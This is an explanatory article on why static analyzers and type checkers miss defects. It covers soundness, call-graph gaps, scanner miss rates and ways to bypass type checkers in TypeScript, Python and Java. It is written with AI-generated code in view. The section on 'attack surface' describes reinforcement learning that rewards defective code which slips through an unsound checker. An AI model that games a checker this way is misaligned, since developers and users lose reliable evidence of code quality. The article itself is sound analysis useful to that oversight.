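# Soundness gaps in static analyzers and the optimization of AI-generated code

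## What does it mean for a static analyzer to be sound?

Static program analysis works out what a program can do from its code, without running it. A static analyzer does this automatically and reports properties or defects of the code. Compilers analyze code to make it faster, and security teams use analyzers to look for weaknesses such as a database query that an outsider can tamper with. Type checkers, which reject code that confuses one kind of data with another, are also static analyzers. Developers of AI models that write code now use these tools to check the models' outputs automatically and help decide which to keep, correct or reward. How far they can trust a favorable result depends on whether the analyzer is sound.

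The usual alternative to static analysis is testing, which runs the program on chosen inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a test suite tries perhaps a few dozen. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) note in *Static Program Analysis* that testing can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. An analyzer reasons about whole sets of values at once, such as "any integer", so an analysis that approximates in the right way can cover every possible execution.

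### Soundness and precision

An analyzer is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property holds in every possible run. Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, writes this as AnalysisClaim(P) → P and points out that it leaves open what the tool claims. A tool that claims "these bugs are real" is sound if it raises no false alarms, while one that claims "there are no bugs other than these" is sound if it misses none. Static analysis mostly uses the second, stricter meaning, which is the one that matters to anyone who acts on a clean report, because it guarantees that a program with no reported bugs has none.

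Tools err in two directions. A false positive, or false alarm, is a report of a defect that does not exist. A false negative is a real defect that the checker does not report. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real. Suppose that 100 programs, 40 of them defective, go through two tools, with invented but plausible results:

| | Sound tool | Useful unsound tool |
|---|---|---|
| Defective programs flagged | 40 | 30 |
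| Defective programs passed (false negatives) | 0 | 10 |
| Good programs flagged (false positives) | 30 | 2 |
| Good programs passed | 30 | 58 |
| Precision | 40 of 70 (57%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Good programs among those passed | 30 of 30 (100%) | 58 of 68 (85%) |

A programmer who reads warnings all day will prefer the unsound tool, because it raises only two false alarms, compared with thirty from the sound one. In *Soundness and Completeness*, Meyer calls "False alarms kill an analyzer" the golden rule of the trade. But the sound tool does better on the table's last row, which Meyer offers as a numerical version of soundness. The unsound tool passes ten bad programs, while the sound tool passes none. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that flags all 100 programs is sound but useless.

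Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, treat the choice between sound and unsound tools as a trade-off among missed bugs, computing time, and the time users spend on the tool. They expected unsound tools to appear first in almost every field, because requiring soundness rules out so many designs, and sound tools to follow where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) cites an evaluation on memory vulnerabilities in which state-of-the-art tools missed most of the bugs in a benchmark.

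### Rice's theorem

No static analyzer can check every program without ever missing a defect or raising a false alarm. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide a nontrivial property of behavior for all programs, where "nontrivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever divides by zero. Take any program that contains no division, and insert a division by zero at the point where it would stop. The altered program divides by zero exactly when the original one stops, so the checker could determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Every real tool must therefore miss some defects, raise some false alarms, or sometimes answer "cannot determine" or never finish. A tool can still give correct answers on very large classes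 of programs, because the theorem only rules out one that is correct for all of them.

Black and Walia (2020), in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show how a sound tool can raise a false alarm. A program reads an integer x, checks that x is not zero, and then divides 1776 by x. The analyzer records the possible values of x as one range, from a minimum to a maximum. After the check, x can be any integer except zero, but a single range cannot leave out zero while keeping the values on both sides of it. A sound tool must not omit any possible value, so it keeps the full range, including zero, and warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. A tool that tracked two ranges would avoid this alarm, but it would use more time and memory and still raise other false alarms.

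Sound tools exist. Black and Walia ran two analyzers for the C language, Astrée and Frama-C, on thousands of programs with planted bugs, under the rule that one incorrect finding disqualifies a tool. Both tools satisfied the criteria, and their output exposed thousands of mistakes in NIST's list of the bugs. However, the test programs were tiny, and the evaluators spent three or four full days getting the tools to report the errors that interested them. Such tools also need an exact description of the target machine, including the width of an integer, and their guarantees hold only as far as that description is correct.

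### Type soundness

For type checkers, the corresponding guarantee is type soundness, which informally means that a program that passes the checker has well-defined behavior when it runs. Robin Milner introduced the idea in 1978, and its slogan is "well-typed programs cannot go wrong". Timany, Krebbers and colleagues explain in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (2024) that the usual proof has two parts. The first shows that a well-typed program stays well-typed after each step of execution, and the second shows that a well-typed program either has finished or has a well-defined next step. Together they imply that execution never gets stuck on a meaningless operation, such as calling the number 5 as if it were a function. "Going wrong" means only getting stuck in this way, so a well-typed program for computing tax can still compute the wrong amount.

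Type systems get around Rice's theorem by rejecting some programs that would run without error. For example, many checkers reject an expression that yields 5 if a condition is true and the word "five" otherwise, and then adds 1, even when the condition is always true. Programmers also help by writing down the types they intend. Xie and colleagues stress that a little extra information from the user can turn an undecidable problem into one that a machine solves in time proportional to the program's length.

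### The soundiness manifesto

Most other analyzers have to accept code as it is written. Ten researchers from universities and from Microsoft, Google and Samsung described how the field does this in a short manifesto, *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015). They wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that does not make unsound choices on purpose. A whole-program analysis models the data that all parts of a program share, unlike a type checker that can examine each part separately.

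The manifesto describes published analyses as consistently having a sound core. They follow both branches where the code branches, and they keep every value a variable may hold. But they handle a few features unsoundly, and specialists know well which ones. JavaScript's `eval`, for instance, runs text as code, and the text may not exist until the program is running. To handle `eval` soundly, the analysis would have to assume that the call can do anything. One such call can wipe out most of what the analysis has established about the program, making the results too vague to use and too large to compute. A practical analysis therefore treats `eval` as doing nothing, unless it can work out the text in advance. Livshits and colleagues call such an analysis "soundy", meaning that it is sound for most of the language, with specific and well-identified exceptions.

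They defend the practice because code editors, bug finders and even many security tools remain useful when they miss things. They object that papers tend to mention the exceptions in passing or assume them silently, which leads a casual reader to conclude that the analysis is sound. The exceptions are also common. Very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` altogether, so the full guarantee of an analysis that is "sound except for `eval`" may apply to almost none of them.

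Smaragdakis, who also signed the manifesto, later measured how much an analysis can report if it allows no exceptions to soundness. A "defensive" analysis of Java reports a set of possible values for a variable only when it can guarantee that the set is complete. On realistic programs, this fully sound analysis gave an answer for about 40% of the variables.

The manifesto's sweeping statement seems somewhat at odds with NIST's results for Astrée and Frama-C, probably because of a difference in scope. Astrée's makers built it for safety-critical C, whose developers will accept days of configuration, while the manifesto is about tools that analyze ordinary industrial programs largely unmodified. The manifesto's complaint about disclosure still holds. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed papers on 246 static security analyzers. Eight of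 the papers contain a proof of soundness, and 147 discuss no limitations. Even a proof may cover less than it seems, since such proofs typically concern a simplified language without the difficult features.

### Soundness gaps and specification gaps

A soundness gap is any case in which a checker reports no problem even though the property it checks fails. This differs from an unchecked region, which is code or behavior that the checker does not model or that someone has configured it to ignore. Code in an unchecked region may still satisfy the property, and there is a soundness gap only if it doesn't.

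Designers leave some gaps deliberately because they have decided that handling certain features soundly would have too many drawbacks. The standard example is `eval`. Other examples are reflection, which lets a Java program choose classes and methods by name while running, and native code, which Java analyzers usually cannot read.

Programmers create other gaps by switching checking off. Most modern analyzers accept comments, annotations or configuration files that silence warnings or skip parts of the code, as *Quieting the Static* (2023) describes. This has a legitimate purpose, since false alarms would otherwise bury the useful reports. But a suppression can also hide more than the programmer intended, a risk that *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brings to developers' attention. Programming languages also have features that let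 programmers bypass some checks, such as TypeScript's `any` and Rust's `unsafe`. The standard type soundness theorem does not cover programs that use unsafe features.

Bugs in an analyzer's own code can also make it unsound. *Checkification* (2025) tests an analyzer's conclusions with run-time checks, and it found a variety of errors, some in the core algorithms and some in third-party libraries. It found errors in the experimental parts of the analyzer but none in the most mature parts, which suggests that such gaps shrink as a tool gets older.

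Maintainers of static analyzers sometimes disagree about whether a soundness gap is a bug or a design decision. In *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) looked for function calls that occur when Java programs run but that analyzers fail to predict. One cause was implicit exceptions, the errors that Java raises by itself when, for example, a program uses an object that does not exist. The maintainers of the analyzer Soot accepted this omission as a defect and fixed it. The maintainers of WALA, a similar tool, called it an intentional tradeoff and agreed that they should document it better. Neither tool issues a warning when it does not handle a construct, so users would have had no sign that anything was missing.

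In a specification gap, by contrast, the checker is right about the stated requirement, but the requirement is too weak. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting function and states the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so even a flawless checker would pass it. Someone has to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. If some run violates the property that the tool checks and the tool reported nothing, the fault is a soundness gap. If no run violates that property and the program is still wrong, the fault is in the specification. Meyer points out that soundness is always relative to a human decision about what counts as a violation.

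Many popular security scanners have never been advertised as sound. They search code for patterns that often indicate trouble, sometimes with a limited analysis of how data moves through the program. Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview*, the documentation of one widely used scanner, states "No soundness guarantees" and tells users to expect both false positives and false negatives. The engine ignores constructs it does not support. A defect that such a scanner misses is still a soundness gap, because the term refers to the missed defect, regardless of what the vendor claimed.

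### Two senses of "attack surface"

Security engineers use "attack surface" for the parts of a system that an outsider can reach and abuse. A checker's gaps form an attack surface when an attacker learns where they are and puts harmful code in them. Researchers do not always plan for such an attacker. Only 28 of the papers in Hermann and colleagues' survey describe any attacker, although 19 papers attribute the attack to a developer or user who can write malicious code.

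An optimization process can find the same gaps without anyone intending it to. Black and Walia draw a similar distinction for flaws in ordinary software, which someone may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. Reinforcement learning, for example, makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In the table of 100 programs, the unsound tool passes 68, ten of them defective, and a reward for passing goes to those ten as well as to the 58 correct ones. If defective programs that pass are easier to produce than correct ones, their share can grow from one round of training to the next.

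## Which program behaviors do static analyzers miss?

Many soundness gaps arise while an analyzer is working out which code can run, before it looks for defects. To follow data between functions, an analyzer needs a call graph, a map of which functions may call which others. If the call graph omits a function that does run, the rest of the analysis omits it too. Analyzers also miss defects that no rule describes. Both causes contribute to the high miss rates of security scanners.

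### How an analyzer builds a call graph

The toy program below handles a customer's order. It defines five functions, and the language provides the rest (`input`, `setting`, `call_by_name`, `print` and `run`).

```
main():
    order = input()
    save(order)
    step = setting("next_step")
    call_by_name(step, order)

save(order):
    log(order)

log(text):
    print(text)

archive(order):
    query = build_query(order)
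    run(query)

build_query(order):
    return "find customer " + order
```

The analyzer begins with `main`, where the program starts, and keeps a list of functions it has yet to examine. Whenever it finds a call, it draws an edge from the caller to the target. It also adds the target to the list if the target has not been on it before.

| Step | Function | Calls in it | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
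| 1 | `main` | `save`, and one call with an unknown target | `save` |
| 2 | `save` | `log` | `log` |
| 3 | `log` | none to the program's own functions | nothing |

After the third step the list is empty and the analyzer stops, with the graph `main` → `save` → `log`. Suppose the settings file contains the word "archive". In a real run, `main` calls `archive`, which calls `build_query` and sends the result to the database. The graph contains neither function. Any analyzer can follow an ordinary call like the one from `archive` to `build_query`, but this one never examines `archive` because it only examines functions it has already reached. A missing edge therefore leaves out every function that is reachable only through it.

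The omitted code contains the program's one serious defect. `build_query` inserts the customer's text directly into a database query, which may let an outsider tamper with the query. A security analyzer would follow the order from `main` into `save` and `log`, find no query, and report no problem. A simpler scanner that checks each function separately would still check `build_query`, but it could not determine whether the text comes from an outsider.

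When an analyzer misses some code, it can also reach wrong conclusions about the code it does analyze. If `archive` set a shared variable to zero and `main` later divided by it, an analyzer that missed `archive` might declare the division safe, even though it had examined every line of `main`.

An analyzer could handle the call by name in several ways. If the program spelled the name out, as in `call_by_name("archive", order)`, the analyzer could read the string and add the edge. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (Li, Tan and Xue, 2017) describes this as the mainstream approach in Java tools. It fails when the name comes from a configuration file or the Internet, or when the program decrypts it while running. The analyzer could instead add an edge to every function that accepts an order. That would be sound here and add only a few false edges, but a large program may have thousands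 of candidates. The analyzer could also mark its answer as incomplete. According to the paper, existing tools either ignore such calls or handle them only partially.

### Dynamic dispatch

Object-oriented programs contain a milder form of the same uncertainty. Suppose a program calls `payment.refund()`, and the classes `Card` and `Voucher` each define their own `refund`. Which version runs depends on the kind of object that `payment` holds at that moment. This is called dynamic dispatch, and it is common in ordinary Java code.

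Analyzers can soundly cover a dynamically dispatched call such as `payment.refund()`. The simplest method, class-hierarchy analysis, adds a call-graph edge to every version of `refund` that the declared type of `payment` allows. These include the version that runs, as long as the analyzer has all the classes. Rapid type analysis considers only classes that are instantiated in the code reached so far, so it removes the edge to `Voucher`'s `refund` if no reachable code creates a `Voucher`. Control-flow analysis narrows the choice further by tracking which objects each variable can hold, so it may find that this particular `payment` is always a `Card`.

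Each step removes only edges that no run can follow, provided the analyzer can read every class and, for the two narrower methods, find every place where the program creates an object. A plug-in added after the analysis breaks the first condition because it may contain a third version of `refund`. The second condition fails when the program creates an object using a class name known only at run time. This doesn't affect class-hierarchy analysis, which doesn't depend on whether an object exists.

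A single call of this kind can cause an analysis to miss an entire library. Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024), in *Total Recall?*, tested eight call-graph builders from four Java analysis frameworks on Xerces, a library of about 192,000 lines for reading XML files. Java programs typically start Xerces through the standard library, which looks up the name of a Xerces class in a system setting and creates an object of that class. All three implementations of control-flow analysis failed to resolve this step, and their graphs contained none of Xerces's own methods (functions that belong to a class). One implementation of rapid type analysis also found none, while the other found every method that ran. The three implementations of class-hierarchy analysis each found about 99% of the methods that ran. A bug finder using one of the graphs without Xerces's methods would have reported no bugs in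 the library.

### Where calls and data disappear

The call by name in the toy program is a simple version of Java's reflection, which programmers use to connect separately written components and to choose in a configuration file which ones to load. Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju (2017), in *Challenges for static analysis of Java reflection*, examined about 460 open-source Java projects and concluded that an analyzer could not ignore reflection in 78% of them. They also found that many code patterns that break the simplifying assumptions of published reflection analyses were widespread in these projects. An exception for reflection therefore applies to most Java software, just as the exception for `eval` applies to most JavaScript software.

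With reflection, the target often exists somewhere in the code, but the analyzer fails to connect it to the call. Dynamic class loading can leave the analyzer without the target code at all. Bodden, Sewe and colleagues (2011) point out in *Taming Reflection* that Java programs can load classes from remote locations or generate them at run time. An analyzer that runs before the program does cannot examine these classes. JavaScript's `eval` raises the same difficulty, and a single string passed to it can both define a new function and call it.

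Java programs can call native code, such as functions written in C and compiled for a particular processor, often for speed or access to the operating system. This code is present at analysis time, but a Java analyzer can read only a function's name, not its body, so it has to guess what the function changes and what kind of object it returns. If it guesses that the function returns no object, the call graph will be missing edges for later calls on the object that is actually returned.

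Static analyzers can miss framework callbacks, which are methods that the framework calls instead of the program's own code. An Android app consists mostly of methods that the Android system calls, for example when a user taps a button. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an app that starts a background task. The app calls Android's `execute` method, and Android then calls the app's `doInBackground` method and afterwards its `onPostExecute` method. Because the app's code never calls these last two methods, an analyzer can include them only if someone has described this behavior of Android to it. The same is true of every other framework that the app uses.

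Static analyzers can also miss changes to data and control flow made through C pointers. A C pointer holds a memory address, and the program may do arithmetic on it, for example to step through a list of numbers. If the arithmetic is wrong, the pointer can land on an unrelated variable. Many analyses assume that a pointer stays within the object where it started, so they miss writes through it that change anything else. If the overwritten memory held a function's address, the program's next call through that address may go somewhere the call graph does not show.

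The C functions `setjmp` and `longjmp` break a different assumption, that every function call returns to its caller. `setjmp` marks a place in the program, and a later `longjmp` returns there directly, abandoning any function calls in between. Suppose a function locks a file, calls a helper, and then unlocks the file. If the helper uses `longjmp` to jump out of the function, the function never unlocks the file. An analyzer that assumes the helper returns would conclude that the function always does.

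### How much of a program goes missing

No tool can compute the complete call graph of an arbitrary program, so researchers measure what static call graphs miss by running programs and recording which methods execute. Any recorded method that is absent from the static graph is a proven omission. A graph's recall is the share of recorded methods it contains, which would be 100% for a sound graph.

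Samhi and colleagues did this on a large scale for Android. They randomly selected 1,000 apps that AndroZoo, a research archive, had collected from app markets in 2023. They also searched the literature and found 61 analysis tools that rely on call graphs. Of these, 21 were open source and 14 of those ran, but the researchers dropped one because it could analyze only six apps. They ran the remaining 13 tools in 25 configurations, with a limit of one hour per app. To record real behavior, they inserted a logging statement into every method of every app and fed each app random taps and other inputs for five minutes.

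On average, the tools missed 61% of the methods that ran. This figure covers the 126 apps that every tool finished analyzing, since a typical tool finished only 58% of the 1,000 apps.

The results showed the same pattern as the toy program. About 20% of the missed methods were entry points, which are called from outside the app's own code. The other 80% were reached through entry points. Several of the most frequently missed methods belonged to add-ons for Flutter, an app framework separate from Android. Seven of the tools missed some methods simply because they read only an app's main code file, and Android apps can spread their code over several.

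Existing remedies made little difference. Three of the tools add missing edges to the graph built by a fourth, FlowDroid, but their graphs were almost the same as FlowDroid's. A published list of 19,510 Android callbacks would have supplied only 379 of the roughly 1.08 million different methods that ran across the 1,000 apps.

Samhi and colleagues consider their results an underestimate. The random inputs exercised only 8% of an average app's methods, and the 126 apps were probably among the simplest. Longer runs would certainly find more missed methods, but the percentage missed could change in either direction. A five-minute run executes mostly start-up code, which may be unusually rich in callbacks. However, the share of missed methods did not rise or fall with the share of code exercised in each app, which suggests that the short runs did not distort it badly.

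Analyzers miss much less in ordinary Java programs. In *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020) recorded 31 real programs while running their built-in tests and additional generated ones. Median recall was 88.4%, so in half of the programs the analysis missed about a ninth or more of the methods that ran. Special support for reflection and similar features raised the median to 93.5% but made the analysis much slower. To the researchers' surprise, objects from native code and calls that the Java virtual machine (the program that runs Java code) makes on its own each caused more of the remaining misses than direct calls through reflection.

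Helm and colleagues object to using tests for such measurements because a test may enter a program at a point where no real user would. A static graph that starts from the normal entry point then seems to miss code that it did not need to include. Sui and colleagues avoided this mismatch by starting the static analysis from the same tests, though the test runs may still differ from normal use. Helm and colleagues chose one realistic starting point for each of four programs. They collected public input files, added inputs by hand to reach unexercised code, and used a fuzzer, which mutates inputs at random and keeps those that reach something new.

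Results varied widely between programs. On Jasml, a small tool for Java class files, seven of the eight graph builders found every method that ran, and the eighth found 99.5%. Batik, a graphics toolkit of about 179,000 lines, was harder to analyze. The table compares how three graph-building algorithms from OPAL, one of the four frameworks, performed on Batik.

| Method (OPAL, on Batik) | Methods that ran and are in the graph | Calls that ran and are in the graph | Calls in the graph that ran | Calls in the graph |
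|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-hierarchy analysis | 97.6% | 93.1% | 0.9% | 5.0 million |
| Rapid type analysis | 63.4% | 59.5% | 9.1% | 314,000 |
| Control-flow analysis | 62.3% | 58.2% | 21.6% | 129,000 |

Class-hierarchy analysis comes close to soundness on Batik by listing five million possible calls, of which fewer than one in a hundred occurred in the recorded runs. The share that can occur is higher, because no set of runs covers everything. An analyzer that followed all five million calls would be slow and would raise many false alarms. The smaller call graphs are more practical, but they omit over a third of the methods that ran.

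Samhi and colleagues observed the same trade-off on Android. FlowDroid missed an average of 1,294 methods per app with class-hierarchy analysis and 1,965 with its most precise algorithm. They could not determine whether the precise algorithms or their implementations caused the additional misses. The Xerces case suggests one likely explanation. A precise algorithm deletes every call for which it finds no matching object, so when it overlooks an object, it deletes real calls.

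Sui and colleagues, by contrast, report that extra precision hardly affected recall. The two findings are compatible because Sui and colleagues tested a different kind of precision. Both of their settings already depended on tracking objects, and the more precise one also distinguished between the places from which a program calls a function.

High scores on small test programs can hide these losses. Helm and colleagues cite PyCG, a call-graph builder for Python, which passes 103 of 112 tests of individual language features but finds only 70% of the calls in five real applications. A tool that fails on just one feature can still miss many calls if programs use that feature at a critical point, such as near the start.

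### How many known vulnerabilities scanners miss

A scanner with a complete call graph would still miss a vulnerability if it had no rule for that kind of flaw. Miss rates for vulnerabilities therefore combine misses caused by gaps in the call graph with misses caused by missing rules.

In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three widely used scanners, CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep, on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects. Half contained a known vulnerability and half its repair. CodeQL stores a program in a database and runs queries on it, Infer analyzes how each procedure affects memory, and Semgrep mostly matches patterns in the text. The researchers counted a vulnerability as found if the scanner raised any relevant alert in the files that the repair changed.

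| Scanner | Vulnerable snapshots with an alert | Repaired snapshots with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

The newest CodeQL release raised no alert on 79% of the vulnerable snapshots. Its detection rate was almost three times that of the 2021 release, but its alerts on repaired code grew just as fast. Semgrep flagged repaired code slightly more often than vulnerable code, even though it seems to do best. For most of these scanners, an alert was almost no help in determining whether the vulnerability was still there. Only Infer's 2024 release distinguished vulnerable code from repaired code even modestly.

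Many of the apparent detections were coincidences. In one version of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic among servers, the 2024 release of CodeQL warned about a possible arithmetic overflow. The repair made the program reject an empty length field but did not change the flagged line, so the same warning appeared before and after. In the cases behind the sharpest drops in score, Tang and colleagues found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts pointed to a line that the repair had changed. The true miss rates are therefore probably higher than the table shows, although a correct alert in another file would not have counted.

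Tang and colleagues traced the genuine misses they found to rules that did not describe the defect and to code that was never analyzed. A user may not notice the second problem. Every Semgrep run in the study reported success, but 79% of the cases carried messages about code that Semgrep could not parse or checks that timed out.

Results for Java are similar. In *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL's standard queries found 20% of 130 known vulnerabilities. QLCoder automatically writes a new CodeQL query for a given vulnerability. For 53% of the vulnerabilities it tried, it produced a query that found the flaw and did not flag the repaired code. In those cases, CodeQL's engine represented the program well enough to detect the flaw and needed only a suitable query. However, writing a query for a known flaw is much easier than anticipating the flaw.

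A clean scanner report is weak evidence of security, but these figures do not carry over directly to newly written code. Many projects run scanners during development and fix what they report, so the flaws that later become known vulnerabilities are disproportionately ones that scanners miss. New code from a person or a model may contain more of the simple flaws that scanners catch. Published miss rates are also hard to compare because, as Hermann and colleagues found, researchers evaluate nearly all security analyzers on benchmarks they made themselves.

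### Malware that hides from analysis

Some programmers use these gaps on purpose. *Systematic Evaluation of the Unsoundness of Call Graph Construction Algorithms for Java* (Reif, Kübler and colleagues, 2018) describes malware as often obfuscated and using reflection to hide its intent. A call graph that omits reflective calls is of limited use against such malware. But reflection alone does not identify malware, since most of the ordinary projects that Landman and colleagues studied also use it in ways that analyzers cannot ignore. This also makes it hard to measure how often malware authors choose such features to hide their intent.

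Samhi and colleagues tested their 13 tools on Scylla, a piece of Android malware whose harmful code starts through an indirect call by the Android system. Only four produced a call graph that reached the trigger. Running the app in a test environment may not expose the harmful code either, because it stays inactive until certain conditions hold.

Static analyzers missed most of the methods in the same study's ordinary apps, although there was little sign that developers had deliberately hidden code. Only two of the 1,000 apps used packing, which compresses or encrypts code until the app runs.

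## What do type checkers leave unchecked?

Type checkers avoid much of the trouble with call graphs because they can examine one function at a time. If the language requires every version of `refund` to return a number, a checker can approve code that adds 1 to the result without working out which version will run. This approach depends on the declared types being correct. They can be wrong because a programmer has overridden the checker, or because the language's rules accept code that violates the declared types.

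### What a type checker promises

A type describes a set of values, such as all integers or all strings. In a sound type system, an expression of a given type only ever produces values from that set, but the set can also include values the expression never produces. For example, a random number between 0 and 1 has the type `number` in TypeScript. Effective TypeScript's *The Seven Sources of Unsoundness in TypeScript* (2021) explains that this is sound because soundness requires types to be accurate but not precise.

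The effect of a wrong type depends on the language. Some compilers insert run-time checks that stop the program when a value has the wrong type. In other languages, the program runs until it reaches an operation that the value does not support, or it produces a wrong result without reporting an error. If the compiled code relies on types to decide how to read and write memory, a wrong type can corrupt unrelated data.

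### TypeScript

TypeScript adds types to JavaScript. The compiler checks the types, then deletes them and outputs ordinary JavaScript. In its design goals, the TypeScript team lists a sound or "provably correct" type system as a non-goal and aims instead to balance correctness and productivity. The language has to accommodate the way people already write JavaScript, and according to the TypeScript handbook page *Type Compatibility*, the designers chose deliberately where to allow unsound behavior.

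Programmers can also switch checking off themselves. The compiler allows any operation on a value of type `any` and lets the program use it almost anywhere. A type assertion, written with `as`, makes the compiler treat an expression as having the type that the programmer names. The compiler rejects a direct assertion from a string to a number, but a detour through `any` gets around this. The following program, which extends an example from the documentation, compiles without errors:

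```
const age = ("23" as any) as number;
console.log(age + 1);          // prints 231
console.log(age.toFixed(1));   // fails: age.toFixed is not a function
```

The second line should print 24, but JavaScript joins the text "23" to the number 1 and the program continues. It fails only on the third line, because `toFixed` formats numbers and does not exist for strings. TypeScript's documentation page *Soundness* notes that a sound language would occasionally check the data at run time, whereas TypeScript's types have no effect on the running program.

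A non-null assertion is an exclamation mark after an expression. It removes `null` and `undefined`, JavaScript's two ways of representing a missing value, from the expression's type. If a program searches for a customer and finds none, `customer!.name` still compiles and then fails at run time.

Sometimes `any` enters a program without anyone writing it. The standard function `JSON.parse`, which converts text from a server into data, returns `any`, so a program can store the result in a variable of type `number` without an assertion, whatever the server sent.

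Other gaps come from the ordinary typing rules. If `xs` is a list of three numbers, the compiler by default gives `xs[3]` the type `number`, but its value is `undefined` because positions start at zero. The compiler also accepts a list of strings where the program expects a list of strings and numbers, as Execute Program's *Everyday TypeScript* describes. The program can then add a number to the list, while other code still treats every item as a string. Unless a stricter setting is on, the compiler also lets a program register a keyboard event handler for mouse events, which have no key code.

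### Python

Python programs run without a type checker, but programmers can add type annotations and check them with separate tools such as mypy and pyright. This approach, called gradual typing, lets a program mix checked and unchecked code. Python's *Type system concepts*, part of the official typing specification, uses the type `Any` for expressions whose types are unknown during checking.

`Any` differs from `object`, the type that contains every Python value. A checker allows an operation on an `object` only if it works for all values, which rules out nearly all operations. It allows an operation on an `Any` if the operation would be correct for at least one type. The checker therefore accepts an integer where an `Any` is required and an `Any` where a string is required, treating `Any` as an integer in the first case and a string in the second. As a result, an integer can reach a string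 variable through an `Any`, even though the checker would reject the direct assignment.

Much of the `Any` in a program is implicit. mypy's *Dynamically typed code* gives as examples function parameters without annotations, lists with no declared element type, and libraries that mypy has no information about. By default, mypy does not check the body of a function that has no annotations. `Any` also spreads, because calling an `Any` or reading one of its attributes usually produces another `Any`. Optional settings warn about some of these cases.

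The specification includes a guideline, called the gradual guarantee, that removing annotations should not cause new type errors. This lets a team annotate old code one function at a time. It also means that people can often reduce the number of error messages by deleting annotations instead of fixing the program.

Python's *Type checker directives* specifies several more ways to bypass type checking. `cast(str, value)` makes the checker treat a value as a string, but at run time it returns the value unchanged without checking it. A `# type: ignore` comment silences all type errors on its line, or in the whole file if it stands alone at the top. Programmers can restrict the comment to one kind of error, but the specification lets a checker ignore the restriction and silence every error on the line.

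Python's interpreter still checks many operations at runtime. Adding 1 to the string "23" raises an error, whereas JavaScript would return "231". But multiplying the same string by 2 yields "2323", so a wrong type can also go unnoticed in Python. A gradually typed language can achieve soundness by checking every value that passes from untyped into typed code, but these checks can slow a program down considerably, and most such languages from industry omit them. In *Revisiting variance*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, carljm wrote that complete soundness is "absolutely not a goal" of the specification, partly because Python does not insert such checks. In the same post, carljm argued that one should be able to demonstrate a real hole in the type system without using `Any`, explicitly or implicitly.

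In the forum thread *Collecting examples of unsoundness*, Python programmers looked for ways to write a function that takes an integer and returns it unchanged, but declares its result to be a string and still passes both mypy and pyright. The accompanying code collection, *unsoundness*, sorts the solutions into 16 categories. `Any`, `cast` and ignore comments account for only three of them. Most of the rest involve ordinary features, such as subclasses that redefine a method in an incompatible way.

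One solution uses exponents. In Python, 2 to the power of 2 is an integer, but 2 to the power of −1 is the fraction 0.5, so the result's type depends on the exponent's sign. When a checker cannot determine the sign, the standard library's type definitions give the result the type `Any`. A participant in the thread called this an "invisible Any". Searching the program for `Any` would not find it, because it appears only in the library's definitions.

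### Java and Scala

Java has the same gap for arrays as TypeScript, but the Java virtual machine catches the error at run time. This example follows one that Tate, in *Java is Unsound*, uses:

```
String[] names = { "Ada" };
Object[] things = names;   // accepted, since every String is an Object
things[0] = 1;             // compiles, then throws ArrayStoreException
```

Array covariance permits the second line, and it lets a single method print or sort arrays of many different classes. Whenever a program stores an object in an array, the virtual machine checks the object against the array's actual element type and raises an error if it does not fit, so the number never gets into the array of strings.

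Java's designers made another deliberate exception in 2004, when they added generics, which are types with parameters, such as `List<String>`. To keep older programs working, the compiler still accepts a plain `List`, which lets a program treat a list of integers as a list of strings. The compiler therefore inserts a hidden cast where the program takes a string out of a `List<String>`. Unlike Python's `cast`, a Java cast to `String` checks the value and raises an error if it is something else.

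Java is unsound even apart from these exceptions, though many people believed otherwise. *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) gives short programs that turn a value of any type into any other type without a cast. Scala, which also runs on the Java virtual machine, has a similar gap. Both languages had been unsound since 2004.

The problem arises when a variable's type serves as evidence about other types. Suppose that an object of some generic type can exist only if every A is also a B. When a variable has this type, the checker lets the program use an A as a B. That would be valid if the variable had to contain an object, but in both languages it can contain null, which stands for no object. The checker can therefore accept the program even if some A is not a B.

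Researchers had published several proofs that large parts of Java were sound. Many used a small core language without null to keep the proofs manageable. Later researchers added the relevant generic types to this core but did not restore null. The proofs were correct for the languages they described. According to Amin and Tate, checking the proofs by machine would not have prevented the mistake.

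When these programs run, one of the hidden casts stops them with an error. Tate attributes this to luck, since the casts exist only for compatibility with code from before 2004. Without them, an attacker could have directly accessed other objects' memory. Tate rejects the objection that nobody would write such code, on the grounds that soundness is a security guarantee and what matters is whether someone can write it.

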